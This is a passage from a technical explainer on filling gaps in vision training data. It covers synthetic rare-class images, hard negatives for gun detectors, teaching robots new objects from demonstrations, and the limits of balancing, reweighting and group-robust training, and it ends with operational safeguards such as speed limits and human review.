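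The realism of the images also matters. Generated pictures raised the score for bald heads on RAPzs from 37.5 to 40.0 with moderate added noise, but the score fell to 23.5 with heavy noise.

Similar methods have helped in driving and robot navigation. *LTDA-Drive* (2025) replaced common objects in driving scenes with generated examples of rare ones, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and used a language model to reject poor pictures. It reports a 34.75% improvement on rare classes over comparable methods. *RareBoost3D* (2025) added simulated laser scans to real ones and improved results on rare classes such as people and bicycles by 3–10%, but two earlier methods still did better on bicycles and motorcycles. In a preliminary experiment, *SidewalkBench* (2026) retrained a navigation model on simulated examples of two situations it handled badly, people crossing and people gesturing. The model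 improved in simulation and in the real world.

### Hard negatives for gun detectors

Adding pictures without guns can reduce false alarms, but it can also make a model miss more guns. In *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning*, Olmos, Tabik and Herrera (2017) trained a classifier on 751 pictures of pistols and 1,056 other pictures, some showing hands holding phones or pens. In a test on 304 pictures with pistols and 304 without, the classifier found 98 pistols and raised 11 false alarms.

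They then kept the number of pistol pictures the same, used 4,716 other pictures, and sorted the training set into 28 classes instead of two. False alarms fell to five, but the classifier found only 85 pistols. Raising the confidence threshold could have had much the same effect. To show that hard negatives help a model distinguish guns from phones, a developer should compare false alarms at thresholds where every version finds the same share of guns. One version should also get ordinary pictures without guns, equal in number to the hard negatives.

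Members of the same research group later found that their pistol detector relied on the way people hold pistols, and confused pistols with phones, banknotes, purses and cards. In *Object Detection Binary Classifiers methodology based on deep learning*, Pérez-Hernández, Tabik and colleagues (2020) therefore gave each of these objects its own category. When they increased the number of harmless objects in the training set from 1,316 to 2,977, a classifier's F1 score across six kinds of object rose from 79.9 to 89.6. After they removed unclear images, leaving 2,221 harmless objects, the score reached 91.1. But many of the new pictures came from surveillance cameras, so the improvement may partly reflect a better match with the test images.

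Changing the model helped too. The researchers added a second stage that compares the possible objects in pairs, for example pistol against phone. On one video, with a low confidence threshold, the second stage cut wrong detections from 630 to 274 and raised correct ones from 1,189 to 1,545. With a high threshold, one version made results slightly worse on another video. The second stage increased processing time from 0.12 to 0.17 seconds per frame.

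More recently, Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, reused these pictures as hard negatives. They kept the phones, banknotes, wallets and cards in their training set without labels, so that training penalised the detector for reporting them as weapons. The detector reached a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 90.2%. They credit the hard negatives for the high precision but give no result for a version trained without them. About 80% of their test images contained a weapon, so precision would be far lower in a school, where almost no images would contain one.

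A detector's own false alarms can also serve as hard negatives. For *A Dataset and System for Real-Time Gun Detection in Surveillance Video* (2021), Qi, Tan and colleagues collected false alarms from cameras already in use and added them to the training set. They describe these images as very helpful but don't measure the effect. Their best classifier still labelled about 4% of harmless test images as guns.

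Some detectors also use the person's posture. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020) reports that this improved results on all its test datasets, but warns that phones, keys and wallets may still cause many false alarms. Posture would probably not have helped with the clarinet, since the vendor said the student was holding it like a rifle.

### Teaching a robot new objects by demonstration

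Sometimes the training set lacks one specific object, such as a part made in only one factory. *Show, Don't Tell* (Akl, Avendano Arbelaez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns such objects from a video of someone handling them. An existing model finds whatever the person is grasping in each frame. A tracker then follows each object backwards and forwards through the video, including when nobody is holding it. The system groups tracks that stay together, labels each object, and uses the resulting images to train a small detector. The whole process takes 4–7 minutes for a 15-second video.

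The researchers compared this detector with three general-purpose models that detect objects matching a written description. The table gives the best result from those models on each measure.

| Test videos | Average precision, from demonstration (%) | Average precision, best other (%) | F1, from demonstration | F1, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' first set | 10 | 6 | 92 | 98 |
| Researchers' second set | 15 | 9 | 95 | 99 |
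| People assembling a toy motorbike | 6 | 19 | 18 | 30 |

The new detector had higher average precision on the researchers' own videos, where the general models found the right kind of object but had trouble telling similar ones apart. On the motorbike videos, a general model called GroundingDINO did better, but only with descriptions that a person had already tested on it. Writing such descriptions is hard. When 16 people had five tries each to describe unfamiliar objects made from construction kits, they failed 43% of the time.

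The researchers also used the detector on a robot that copied a person's sorting of objects. They report fewer missed and confused objects than with the general models, but don't give a success rate. The detector sometimes failed to recognise an object from an angle that the demonstration hadn't shown, and a person then had to steer the robot to a better view.

The system fills the training-data gap only for objects. After watching someone carry a cello case, it could learn to find the case, but the robot's person detector would be no better at finding the carrier. The researchers say the tracking and training steps can start from any marked region, so a similar system could perhaps collect images of the person too.

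### When balanced data is not enough

Balancing a training set gives each group, or each combination of features, the same number of images. Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested balancing with photographs in which men and women appeared equally often with each object or activity. They trained one model to name the objects or activities, and another to guess people's gender from the first model's answers. The second model guessed gender better from those answers than from the correct labels, so the first model had amplified the association between gender and the objects or activities.

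Unlabelled features could explain this. If men and women each appear in 500 pictures of cooking, but many of these also include children, who appear more often with women elsewhere in the dataset, a model could link children with cooking, and women with both. A dataset with equal numbers of guns and phones could still contain a shortcut if most of the guns are outdoors. Wang and colleagues reduced the amplification by training their model to discard information about gender, while keeping most of its accuracy.

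Reweighting leaves the images as they are but makes rare ones count for more in training:

weighted loss = w₁a₁L₁ + w₂a₂L₂ + w₃a₃L₃ + …

Setting each weight w to 1/a, where a is a subgroup's share of the training set, gives every subgroup's average loss L equal influence. If 100 of 10,000 images show wheelchair users, each of those images, along with any labelling mistake in it, then counts 99 times as much as one of the others. Reweighting also adds no new images of wheelchairs, and *LTDA-Drive* notes that such methods struggle when the rare examples lack variety.

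Group-robust training concentrates on whichever subgroup currently has the highest loss. It looks for the model that minimises:

worst-group loss = max(L₁, L₂, L₃, …)

The training program tracks each subgroup's loss and keeps increasing the weight of the subgroups with the highest loss. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) found that this does little for a large network that has memorised its training images, because the loss is then close to zero for every subgroup. When they limited memorisation, for example by stopping training early, accuracy on the worst subgroup rose by 10–40 percentage points on three tasks, two of which used images, while average accuracy stayed high.

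The method can still make a detector worse for most people. Suppose ordinary training leaves a detector missing 2% of 99,000 people without mobility aids and 30% of 1,000 wheelchair users. Group-robust training might change these rates to 3% and 12%. The detector would miss 180 fewer wheelchair users but 990 more people without mobility aids. A developer would have to decide whether that is acceptable, or collect more images to improve both rates.

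Group-robust training also needs subgroup labels, and it gives no special protection to a subgroup nobody listed. If the worst subgroup consists of people almost completely hidden behind boxes, its error will stay high however the system is trained. Group-robust training would keep giving those images more weight, making the system less accurate on other images.

### Safeguards outside the training images

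If a training set has pictures of wheelchair users but no label for them, the developer needs a wider label set, like the nine categories in *PMMA*. Annotators must then relabel the old images, because training would otherwise keep penalising the detector for finding unlabelled wheelchair users. Finer categories also have fewer examples each. If 1,000 images are split evenly among five categories, nothing learned from one category helps with another, and the learning-curve exponent is 0.5, the reducible part of the error is about 2.2 times as high as with one category. It is safer to label everyone "person" and record the mobility aid separately, so that the system can still detect the person when it confuses a walker with a wheelchair.

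A robot can also follow a rule that doesn't depend on recognition, such as slowing down for anything that moves and anything large enough to hide a person who might start moving. The rule has to apply whatever the object's label. If it covered only unidentified objects, it would not protect the person in the warehouse, because the detector confidently labelled the box "carton". Uber adopted a related safeguard after the Tempe crash, when it decided to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes.

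Such a broad rule causes needless stops. If a hospital robot stops 200 times a day for swinging doors, curtains and empty trolleys, for ten seconds each time, it loses about 33 minutes a day.

Another option is to restrict where, when or how fast a system operates. A hospital with few night-time images of wheelchair users could keep its robots off the wards at night until it has more. It could also make them drive more slowly, since braking distance rises with the square of speed. At a deceleration of 1 m/s², a robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs about 1.1 metres to stop, but only 13 centimetres at 0.5 m/s. At the slower speed, a 60-metre corridor would take two minutes instead of 40 seconds. These limits reduce the harm from a missed detection without improving the detector, and they depend on staff enforcing them.

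Dumitru and Spînu used videos of fire and smoke to measure the benefit of requiring a detection to persist over several frames. The rule cut false alarms from 13 to one across 25 harmless clips, but the system detected 23 of the 24 real fire or smoke events instead of all 24. They didn't measure the rule's effect on weapon alerts.

Human review can catch some of the errors that last for many frames, but it takes time. If each check takes 20 seconds, 2,500 initial flags require almost 14 hours of work. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel 15 metres while waiting ten seconds for an answer, so it would have to stop first. Reviewers also make mistakes. Those told that a missed gun is the worst outcome will tend to forward doubtful images, as Omnilert's reviewers did at Kenwood, while tired or hurried ones may dismiss a real weapon. A school or vendor could measure both kinds of error by occasionally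 adding staged clips of phones and replica guns to the reviewers' queue, as long as the system stops those clips from reaching the police.
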